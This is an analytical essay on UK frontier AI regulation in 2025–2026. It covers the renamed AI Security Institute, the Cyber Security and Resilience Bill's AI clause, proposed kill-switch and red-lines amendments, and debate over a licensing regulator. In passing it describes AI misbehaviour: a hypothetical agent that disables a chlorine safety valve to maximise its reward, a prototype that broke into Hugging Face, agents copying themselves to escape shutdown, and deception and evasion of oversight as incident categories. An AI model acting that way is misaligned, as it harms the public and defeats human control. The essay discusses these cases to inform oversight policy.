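Safety means preventing harm from a system's operation, including accidental harm. Security means protection against people who intend harm. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent decide how much chlorine to add to the supply. If the agent misreads a faulty sensor and adds ten times too much, that is a safety failure. It is a security failure if a criminal causes the same overdose by hiding instructions in a supplier's email that the agent reads. The water is equally dangerous in both cases, and a valve that cannot open beyond a safe rate would prevent either overdose.

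Safety and security differ in what counts as evidence. If the agent has handled 10,000 ordinary emails without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 such emails. That record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the criminal, who can keep trying until one email works. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks, but an attacker looks at the defences before choosing what to try.

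Now suppose the agent disables the valve because its instructions reward it for killing bacteria. Nobody attacked the company and no part broke. This kind of loss of control doesn't fit neatly under either heading, although it was the main worry behind the October clause.

### The new name and the Paris summit

Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists. The government said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the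 announcement unless bias had never been much of its work.

On the same day, the government announced its agreement with Anthropic, mainly about using the company's models in public services. In a single press release, ministers promised a tougher approach to AI's dangers and a closer partnership with one of the companies the Institute tests.

Three days earlier Britain had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported, including France, India and China. The non-binding text called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and secure. A British government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also refused to sign. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

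Many people concluded that Britain had followed Washington in both Paris and Munich. The government denied this about the declaration, and its stated reason matches the change it made three days later. But the government could have had both motives, since a minister who wanted to please the new administration would also have found "security" easier to defend than "safety".

### What the Institute went on studying

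The best way to tell whether more than the Institute's name changed is to compare the plans it began with in November 2023 to the research agenda it published in May 2025.

| Subject | November 2023 plans | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, with new money for research |
| How well safeguards resist attack | Included | Included |
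| Manipulation and other effects on people | Included | Included, as "human influence" |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a separate subject | A dedicated team |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Included | Dropped |

The Institute's research changed less than its name. Its first published tests, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, agents and safeguards, so the government mostly removed planned research rather than existing research. Work on safety cases continued into the summer of 2025. In July that year the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. This is safety research because it concerns what a system does when nobody is attacking it.

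The change was a real loss for people worried about discrimination, because the state's best technical team would no longer investigate it. Other regulators still had powers over discrimination but had fewer people who understood the models.

### Who has to prove what

The change of emphasis affected the law more than laboratory work. Industrial safety law puts the burden of proof on the company. Security policy usually deals with enemies who would not write a safety case, so the state gathers intelligence, finds weaknesses and helps likely victims defend themselves.

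The government's plans of 12 October 2026 kept the focus on security. Two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, and the Cabinet Office announced that it would extend the work. Narayan said he wanted Britain to be "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI. In his speech that day, he also promised that ministers "won't look to law alone". The plans included support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. A regulator would need that skill to assess safety cases, but ministers proposed to support the field without requiring developers to undergo verification.

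The big advantage of defence over licensing is that it helps whichever model the attacker uses. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer against an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen copy of either, and no British licence could control all three. But defence requires thousands of hospitals, councils and water companies to protect themselves against a danger that a handful of developers understand much better. Better computer security also does nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a biological virus.

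Security regulation can include licensing, though. The operator of a civil nuclear site needs an approved security plan as well as a site licence, and ONR judges both. Parliament has also often made companies responsible for security. British telecoms companies, for example, have had legal duties to secure their networks since 2021. If ministers had wanted a licensing law for frontier AI, they could have defended it on security grounds, perhaps more easily than on any other.

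The dates also weaken the strong form of the explanation. The promised AI bill had already missed its first deadline before Kyle went to Munich, and ministers were still promising it five months later. Renaming the Institute did not end the promise, but it probably influenced which bill ministers chose once they wanted to act.

### The cyber bill before the AI clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require essential services to protect their computer systems. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) calls it the most significant reform of British cyber security law in nearly a decade. The bill extends the rules to large data centres, outside firms that run other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers", companies on which essential services depend. Regulated organisations must take proportionate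 precautions, give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

None of this was about frontier AI. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that when MPs debated the bill on 16 June 2026, one proposal before them was a review of regulated organisations that foreign states own or control. MPs were thinking more about hostile governments than about software acting on its own.

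Written evidence published by UK Parliament had already warned that if an AI system failed in a new way, the regulator would log the failure as an ordinary incident, because the reporting rules covered how many users were affected and for how long, but not whether AI was the cause. Nobody would notice the pattern, and the same failure could happen again at another company. The evidence proposed adding a simple flag to the incident report. The national response team would pass flagged reports to the Institute, which would look for patterns and warn other sectors.

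In September the government proposed a different power. Amendments from Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order an essential service to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product if it creates a risk to national security. The order goes to the British customer, wherever the supplier is based. A minister could tell a water company to disconnect a foreign AI agent, and the developer would lose a contract without breaking any British rule. ONR has much the same leverage over an AI developer through a nuclear site licence.

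Ministers could also require essential services to refer certain purchases to them in advance, which looks a little like a permissioning regime for buying technology. It would not cover a developer with no customers among those services.

### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

Meanwhile, members of both Houses wanted a way to switch off dangerous AI. In June the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed what he called "last-resort powers". UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, who are Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members and an independent.

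The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without the clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports three votes on amendments that day. In one, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology.

Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then took the shutdown proposal to the Lords. Their version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves power to shut down a data centre or a widely used AI system. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

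- something had compromised the computer systems of an essential service or another regulated organisation;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this;
- the result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres and large AI providers would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the government and practise for an emergency. After a shutdown they would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before starting again. Ignoring these duties could mean up to two years in prison, the same maximum as for operating a reactor without a licence.

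Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that peers saw the power as a "vital safety net". It had practical problems. A British minister can cut the electricity to a data centre in Slough, but a model serving British users may be running in Virginia, and an agent that has copied itself elsewhere would keep running. Shutting down a data centre could also do a good deal of harm. In the Lords debate that Westminster Brief transcribed, the minister pointed out that data centres hold everything from NHS patient records to financial systems. Supporters could fairly reply that this is why the clause called for rehearsals, since it is better to learn which hospitals depend on a data centre during an exercise than during an emergency.

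Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported a different complaint, that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology. Britain would need something to replace any foreign model it switched off.

Peers considered the amendment in Grand Committee in early September. An amendment can pass at that stage only if nobody present objects, so the government could block it without winning a vote. The clause ministers produced in October dealt with investigating and preventing incidents, and in November the MPs' committee still listed the power to halt deployment among the gaps in British law.

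The National Cyber Security Centre already recommends that organisations using AI agents keep the ability to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The advice is voluntary.

### The clause of 19 October

A week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled its own AI amendment. It concerns incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent, the danger the Cabinet Office had described as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Telecompaper reported that the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. This is close to what the written evidence had asked for. Consultation with industry and detailed regulations would follow, so the clause would mostly give ministers power to make rules later.

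Ministers chose the cyber bill at least partly because it was convenient. The summer's incidents had made them want to act soon, the AI bill did not exist, and the cyber bill was already halfway through the Lords. They had used the crime bill in the same way in March.

Smith's account of the clause was much more alarming. She read it as allowing ministers to regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world", with wide discretion to inspect them, test their systems, make them test their own models and punish those that refused. The government's factsheet on agentic AI resilience presents the same clause as a narrow measure. Both are fair up to a point, because Smith was describing how far the powers could extend and the government was describing how it meant to use them.

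Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* correctly states that the bill covers companies that provide relevant services in Britain, whether or not they are established there. A San Francisco developer that provides those services in Britain is therefore covered even if it has no London office.

But being an AI developer is not enough to bring a company within the bill. The likeliest route is designation as a critical supplier. As introduced, the bill allowed a regulator to designate a company that directly supplies an essential service or another regulated organisation, if an incident affecting the supplier's systems could cause serious disruption to the economy or everyday life. Three cases show how much this leaves out:

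- An American company sells a hosted AI agent to most of Britain's electricity networks. A regulator could probably designate it, and inspectors could then ask how it keeps the agent under control.
- A Chinese laboratory publishes open weights, and an energy company downloads them. Smith thinks the laboratory could count as a critical supplier too. That seems doubtful, because it has no contract with the energy company and may not know that it exists. The energy company would still have to manage the risk.
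- A developer tests a prototype on its own servers, and the prototype breaks into another company. No essential service uses it, so the clause would not apply unless a regulator had already designated the developer because of some other product.

The last case is roughly what happened at Hugging Face, so the clause that followed the summer's incidents might not have covered the worst of them.

How widely regulators would use the power is harder to predict. The bill has twelve sectoral regulators, and they could reach different views of the same developer. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer, wanted them to designate a supplier only if its failure would threaten many organisations at once, not just one. His amendment would have excluded most small AI firms, but it would have done little to exclude the largest developers, whose models are used almost everywhere.

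Smith also objected that regulation already delays the foreign models Britain depends on. She cited GovAI's finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the European Union. The figures suggest that heavier regulation delays or prevents some releases, but they also show that companies released 93% of models in Britain without such a delay. The delays came before the clause, so something else must have caused them.

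Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. Peers were due to debate the clause one week after the government tabled it, at the last stage suited to substantial amendments. The timetable in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Commons had finished its detailed work in June. MPs must approve anything the Lords add, but they usually do so after a short debate. Parliament can then approve or reject regulations but can hardly ever amend them, so MPs would receive most of the rules on AI agents as a finished text.

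The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Burnham promised another amendment after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Even after it passes, companies will have to do little under the clause until there are regulations.

### How close any of this came to permission

| Proposal | Who would have to act | When the state could step in | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
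| Government's AI clause | Regulated organisations and some of their suppliers | Around incidents in which people lose control of an agent | No |
| Government's power over suppliers | The supplier's British customer | When a product threatens national security | No, though ministers could block its use by an essential service |
| Peers' shutdown power | Data centres and large AI providers | In a catastrophic emergency | No |
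| Lord Clement-Jones's powers for the Institute | Frontier developers and operators | When a system fails the Institute's standards | No, but the Institute could suspend it |
| Peers' "red lines" | Providers of AI services covered by the bill | Before release in Britain | Yes |

The government's clause would give the state powers similar to an HSE inspector's, but without HSE's right to refuse permission. A supplier might have to admit inspectors, hand over test results and pay a penalty, but it could release its next model while the regulator was still reviewing it. The clause also imposes no duty to make a safety case. Ministers could introduce part of that duty through regulations, for example by requiring a supplier to write down how it might lose control of an agent and what it has done to prevent that. This would require only documentation, and only from suppliers of essential services.

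Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for the Institute went further. It would have let the Institute set safety standards for frontier systems whose abilities posed a material risk to the computer networks behind essential activities, inspect their developers, and order them to restrict or suspend a system that fell short. That would have made the Institute a regulator of those systems, though developers would not have needed permission in advance.

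The red lines clause would have created a true permissioning regime. Before making an AI service available in Britain, a provider would have had to show that the service could not, among other things, evade shutdown, help hostile groups develop biological weapons for attacks on critical infrastructure, or greatly speed up sophisticated cyberattacks. The Institute would then have had to assess and approve the service.

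The red lines clause from Baroness Kidron and her co-sponsors would have required an inability argument, meaning that developers had to show a model could not cause the harm in question. By then, developers could no longer show this for the strongest models. Anthropic could hardly have demonstrated that Mythos was incapable of speeding up an attack, however good its safeguards. An offshore operator is allowed to accept that gas will burn and argue that the platform can contain the fire. The clause did not allow the equivalent argument, that safeguards could contain a dangerous capability, so it would have come close to banning the most capable models.

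It might also have covered nothing, because it applied to AI products that counted as "relevant digital services" under the cyber rules, and it was unclear whether that term included AI models. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had to table another amendment to find out.

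## The regulator MPs proposed in 2026 and the ministers' objection

Peers had tried to use a bill about computer networks to require permission for AI models. The same autumn, two parliamentary committees called for new legislation on AI itself, and one listed most of the powers a safety regulator would need. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested. His main objection was that Britain depends on models built abroad and could lose access to them.

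### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's six MPs and six peers had started their inquiry in July 2025 and held ten hearings. They wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. They also considered requiring prior approval for high-risk activities, which would be a permissioning regime.

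The committee was mainly worried about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Its examples included fake sexual images, software that profiles prisoners, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. These harms build up over many separate decisions, unlike an explosion on an offshore platform. A regulator set up to prevent them would therefore need different expertise from one that judged whether a model could help someone make a virus.

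But both kinds of regulator would need evidence from the developer. The committee found that powerful technology companies were too free to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, which would put due diligence duties on developers as well as users. The new body would oversee the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

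### Ten gaps and their offshore counterparts

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with frontier models. It agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the first hearing of its AI safety inquiry, though it also used evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and work. By contrast, Lord Cullen's inquiry into a single disaster, Piper Alpha, sat for 180 days.

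The MPs identified ten gaps in the British framework. Offshore law has a counterpart for nine of them:

| Gap | Offshore oil and gas | Frontier AI in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of acceptable risk | The ALARP test and HSE's numerical limits | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Access to models | Inspectors can enter and demand documents | The Institute tests by agreement |
| Independent verification | A verifier examines the parts that matter most to safety | Developers decide who checks their claims |
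| Internal use, training and containment | Duties begin before the company sells any oil | No specific duty |
| Safety evidence before release | The regulator must accept a safety case before production | Developers publish what they choose |
| Incident reporting | Companies must report dangerous occurrences | No general duty |
| Power to stop | The regulator can suspend the safety case or prohibit operation | No power to block a release |
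| Irreversible release | No close counterpart | No specific safeguard |
| Liability and redress | Oil companies must show they could pay for an accident | Ordinary law, which divides responsibility unclearly |
| Whistleblowers | Ordinary employment law, plus elected safety representatives | Ordinary employment law |

The committee's summary doesn't mention oil platforms, nuclear sites or safety cases. It presents its proposals, which include a framework of digital rights, as ways to manage AI and digital risks. The proposals may therefore resemble offshore law because both address the same problem, not because the committee borrowed from it. To stop a company from operating something dangerous, a regulator needs to know what the company is doing, and it needs a standard to judge it by and the power to refuse permission.

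In the offshore scheme, the other checks depend on the safety case. The verifier checks equipment that the case relies on, inspectors compare the platform with what the case describes, and the regulator can veto the case. The MPs, by contrast, list pre-release evidence as one of ten gaps. A bill that filled each gap separately could give a regulator plenty of information without requiring the developer to explain how that information shows the risk is acceptable.

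The committee's summary refers to an absence of "safety-proof evidence before release". If Parliament required literal proof of safety, no frontier model could pass, and HSE doesn't require such proof even for oil platforms.

### Why access, evidence and a veto depend on one another

According to the committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a new model before release, learn of incidents, or get a response when it disagrees with a company about safety. Closing each of these gaps requires a different power, and each power has little effect without the others.

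Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can find flaws in the software of hospital ventilators. The developer believes its safeguards will stop criminals from using this ability.

- **Access only:** officials test the model and get past the safeguards in an afternoon. They tell the developer, which disagrees about how serious this is and releases the model anyway.
- **Evidence only:** the developer submits a well-argued document, based on tests that its own staff ran. Officials suspect that the tests were too easy but can't run harder ones.
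- **Power to stop only:** officials can halt the release, but they don't learn about the ventilators until a hospital reports an attack.

With all these powers, officials could compare the developer's argument with their own tests and hold back the model until the developer had fixed the safeguards. This is roughly what an offshore inspector does. Peter Kyle's abandoned bill would have given officials access and some evidence but, as far as he described it, no veto.

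A regulator with a veto needs a deadline for using it. An oil company submits its safety case six months before production, and six months is half the useful life of some AI models. Parliament could give an AI regulator 30 days to respond, with an extension for serious problems. Developers would care more about what happens if the regulator misses the deadline than about almost anything else in the bill. The law could let them go ahead, which would make it a submission law with a waiting period, or make them keep waiting, which would make it an acceptance law.

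The MPs' list also covers models that developers use only internally, such as the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Before its October hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed asking developers whether they would accept having to report deceptive behaviour, unauthorised copying and evidence that human control was failing. All of these can arise before a model goes on sale.

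### Who would decide

The MPs wanted a regulator separate from the Institute. A good argument for separation is that developers may speak less frankly to the Institute if it can fine them. The argument against separation is that Britain has few people who can judge a frontier model, and two public bodies would compete to hire them. HSE combines advice and enforcement in one organisation, so separation is not essential.

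The committee also thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce had said much the same about nuclear power a year earlier, although it wanted less caution and the MPs wanted more. Ministers could set the general standard and leave decisions about individual models to the regulator. If they made those decisions too, they would be judging companies whose investment they were trying to attract, the same conflict that two trade unionists saw in offshore oil in 1980.

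Besides new powers over developers, the MPs suggested a statutory duty to prevent harm, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, digital rights and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would resemble the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which apply to nearly every employer and rarely require them to get permission first. It would let a regulator prosecute a careless developer, but usually only after the harm had occurred.

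### Reynolds's objection

Ministers had opposed compulsory assessments before, for a different reason. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that the government preferred to regulate nearly all AI based on how it is used. The 2023 white paper had made the same argument.

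By December the argument was about dependence. Reynolds told the BBC that the government understood the public demand for action, but that a law would be "counterproductive" if it cost Britain access to frontier models, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*. He added that these models come first from the United States and then, after a time lag, from China. His objection has three premises and a conclusion:

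1. Companies build frontier models abroad.
2. If Britain imposed a legal duty on them, they might withhold their models from Britain.
3. Britain would lose more from this than it would gain from the duty.
4. No country should therefore expect to pass such a law on its own.

Reynolds went further, saying this was something that no one country "could pass a law for". That doesn't follow from the premises, because Parliament can pass a law even if it would be unwise. South Korea, for example, has had an AI law in force since January 2026 that includes safety duties for developers of very large models and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

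Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported a more modest version of the objection. Reynolds said solving the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law. That is true, but the same is true of every safety law; the offshore regulations, for example, did nothing about platforms outside British waters.

### Where companies build the models

The MPs largely accept the first premise. Their report describes most of the leading developers as American or Chinese firms beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". They concede more than they need to, because Parliament can regulate what a company sells in Britain even if British inspectors can't enter its foreign headquarters. The power over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 can apply to foreign services, and so can the October cyber clause.

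Google DeepMind, a leading developer, is also partly an exception. It makes the Gemini models and has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American and its models run in data centres around the world. A British court could reach its managers and many of its researchers. The company could move the work abroad, but moving a large research laboratory is harder than blocking British customers.

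Britain has less leverage over the other AI developers than it had over the operator of Piper Alpha. That operator, Occidental, was also American, but Britain controlled the oil. When Occidental sold its British North Sea business to the French company Elf in 1991, the oil stayed where it was, and the next operator needed an accepted safety case, whatever its nationality. An AI developer that leaves Britain takes its model with it and loses only its British customers.

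### Whether developers would leave

Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain already does this with pesticides, and foreign manufacturers apply to HSE for approval because they want the business.

The pesticide example also partly supports Reynolds. Manufacturers often don't think it worth paying for approval to use a product on a minor crop, so HSE runs a separate scheme that lets growers ask to extend an existing approval. Requiring prior approval does keep some products out of small markets, though regulators can sometimes reduce the loss.

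Whether a developer would wait for a British test or leave the market depends on how much each would cost it. Suppose a model will earn £600 million in Britain in the year before a better one replaces it. A four-week test would cost the developer about £46 million in lost sales, and preparing the evidence might cost another £10 million. Leaving would cost it the full £600 million, so it would wait.

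That calculation assumes the developer has enough chips to serve everyone. If chips are scarce, it could sell Britain's share of its capacity to customers elsewhere, and leaving Britain might cost it almost nothing. It might also refuse a cheap British test because it feared that fifty other countries would each demand their own. Nick Clegg made this complaint on behalf of Meta in 2024.

The best available figures, which Smith cited against the cyber clause, come from GovAI. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Unlike Britain, the EU has an AI law that places duties on the developers of the largest models. If that law explained the whole difference, it would have led companies to delay or withhold four more releases in every hundred.

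Those figures make a general exodus look unlikely, but they don't rule out the loss of an important model. They group short delays with permanent refusals, and may count a minor release as much as a major one. Other European rules, such as those on data protection, may explain some of the difference. The EU is also a much bigger market than Britain, so companies will tolerate more to sell there. Its AI law does not make them wait for a regulator's permission. An acceptance regime in Britain alone would therefore give companies more reason to delay or withhold models than anything the figures cover.

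A Chinese laboratory that releases open-weight models can't easily withhold them from British users, so Britain would not lose those models. But the laboratory could also ignore a British legal duty if it had no business in Britain.

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that people at the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told the government that intervention was needed. Companies that ask for intervention seem less likely to leave over it, although they may want rules that bind their competitors everywhere.

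Reynolds's argument is weakest against the lighter duties. Having to report an incident or keep a written safety case gives a developer little reason to leave Britain, since neither delays a release.

### What Britain would lose and gain

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. At the top of that range, the economy would gain up to £38 billion in extra output each year and be up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

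If a safety law delayed all of this by one month, output would be about £3.2 billion a year lower, or about £1 billion lower at the bottom of the range. At a round £2 million per death prevented, the law would have to prevent about 1,600 expected deaths a year to justify the larger loss. The real cost would probably be lower, because people could keep using last month's models.

Permanent exclusion would be far more expensive, because Britain could lose much of the £400 billion, and very few safety laws would be worth that. The third premise is therefore plausible for a law that drives developers away, but much less plausible for one that makes them wait a few weeks. In the reported parts of the interview, Reynolds didn't give a probability for either outcome.

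A stronger argument for his position is that a British duty could lead a developer to withhold a model from Britain but release it elsewhere. Criminals abroad could then use it against British hospitals, while the hospitals could not use it to find their own weaknesses. Constantin notes that the Institute had just found that two OpenAI models could break through its hardest hacking test in five hours.

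Parliament could reduce this problem by letting hospitals, banks and other defenders use a model while the regulator was still deciding whether to allow its general release. Anthropic already limits some models to approved partners. The exemption would help only if the developer was willing to serve those customers under British law.

Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials also worry the Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. This is separate from losing commercial access, because British customers could keep a model that the Institute never tested. The September episode, in which Anthropic withheld a model from the Institute, makes the worry reasonable, but it also shows that the Institute can lose access even if Britain passes no law.

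### Joint rules among several countries

Reynolds said that having rules but nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. One answer is for Britain to regulate jointly with other countries, so that their combined market is too large for companies to leave. Britain produces about 3% of the world's economic output, and the EU about a sixth. Together with Japan, Canada and South Korea, they produce more than a quarter.

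Common rules and a national law can support each other. The countries could agree on one safety case and recognise each other's decisions, so that a developer would wait once instead of five times. Britain plans something somewhat similar for self-driving vehicles, using the United Nations safety case rules within its own permissioning scheme.

Joint rules take time, and the group would still not include the United States, where most of the developers are. The White House might treat a test by several allies as a bigger provocation than a test by one. Members would also have to agree on how much risk to accept, and British ministers have not yet agreed on that among themselves.

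Britain's experience with offshore safety suggests that joint rules need not come first. It began requiring offshore operators to get the regulator's acceptance of their safety cases in 1992, and the EU didn't agree its directive on offshore safety until 2013. Britain could act alone partly because companies couldn't move the oil fields to another country.

### Burnham's four principles and the G20

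The government's alternative is an international agreement. Andy Burnham set out four principles for one on 30 November, and Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript:

- **Control:** AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
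- **Independent verification:** outside experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps by working inside the laboratories.
- **AI for good:** developers should concentrate on getting models to people who will use them well and keeping them from those who won't.

Burnham said he was responding partly to a letter in which the Institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Institute stressed that this was highly uncertain. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

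The prime minister plans to build support for the principles at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and then bring governments together during 2027. Unlike an agreement among Britain's allies, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report, and they do cover incident reporting and independent checks. They don't include a regulator's power to refuse a release. The principle of control is that people should be able to intervene, but it doesn't specify whether those people would work for the developer or the state.

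Six days later, Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent testing. His position is compatible with Burnham's if ministers want verification to become an international norm before making it a legal duty in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had also just called for pre-release testing to become the norm. But developers have broken or weakened voluntary promises before, and the G20 cannot fine them. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken a statement. The White House has reportedly warned members against regulating AI.

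The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an international convention as well as domestic law, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its presidency. Parliament could pass an Act in the meantime and let ministers bring the duties into force once enough other countries had agreed to similar ones. British Acts often leave the starting date to ministers. This would meet much of Reynolds's objection, because developers would not face duties that only Britain imposed.

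Even with a convention, Parliament would still have to pass that Act before a regulator could hold back a model, because in Britain a treaty binds the government but does not by itself create duties for companies.
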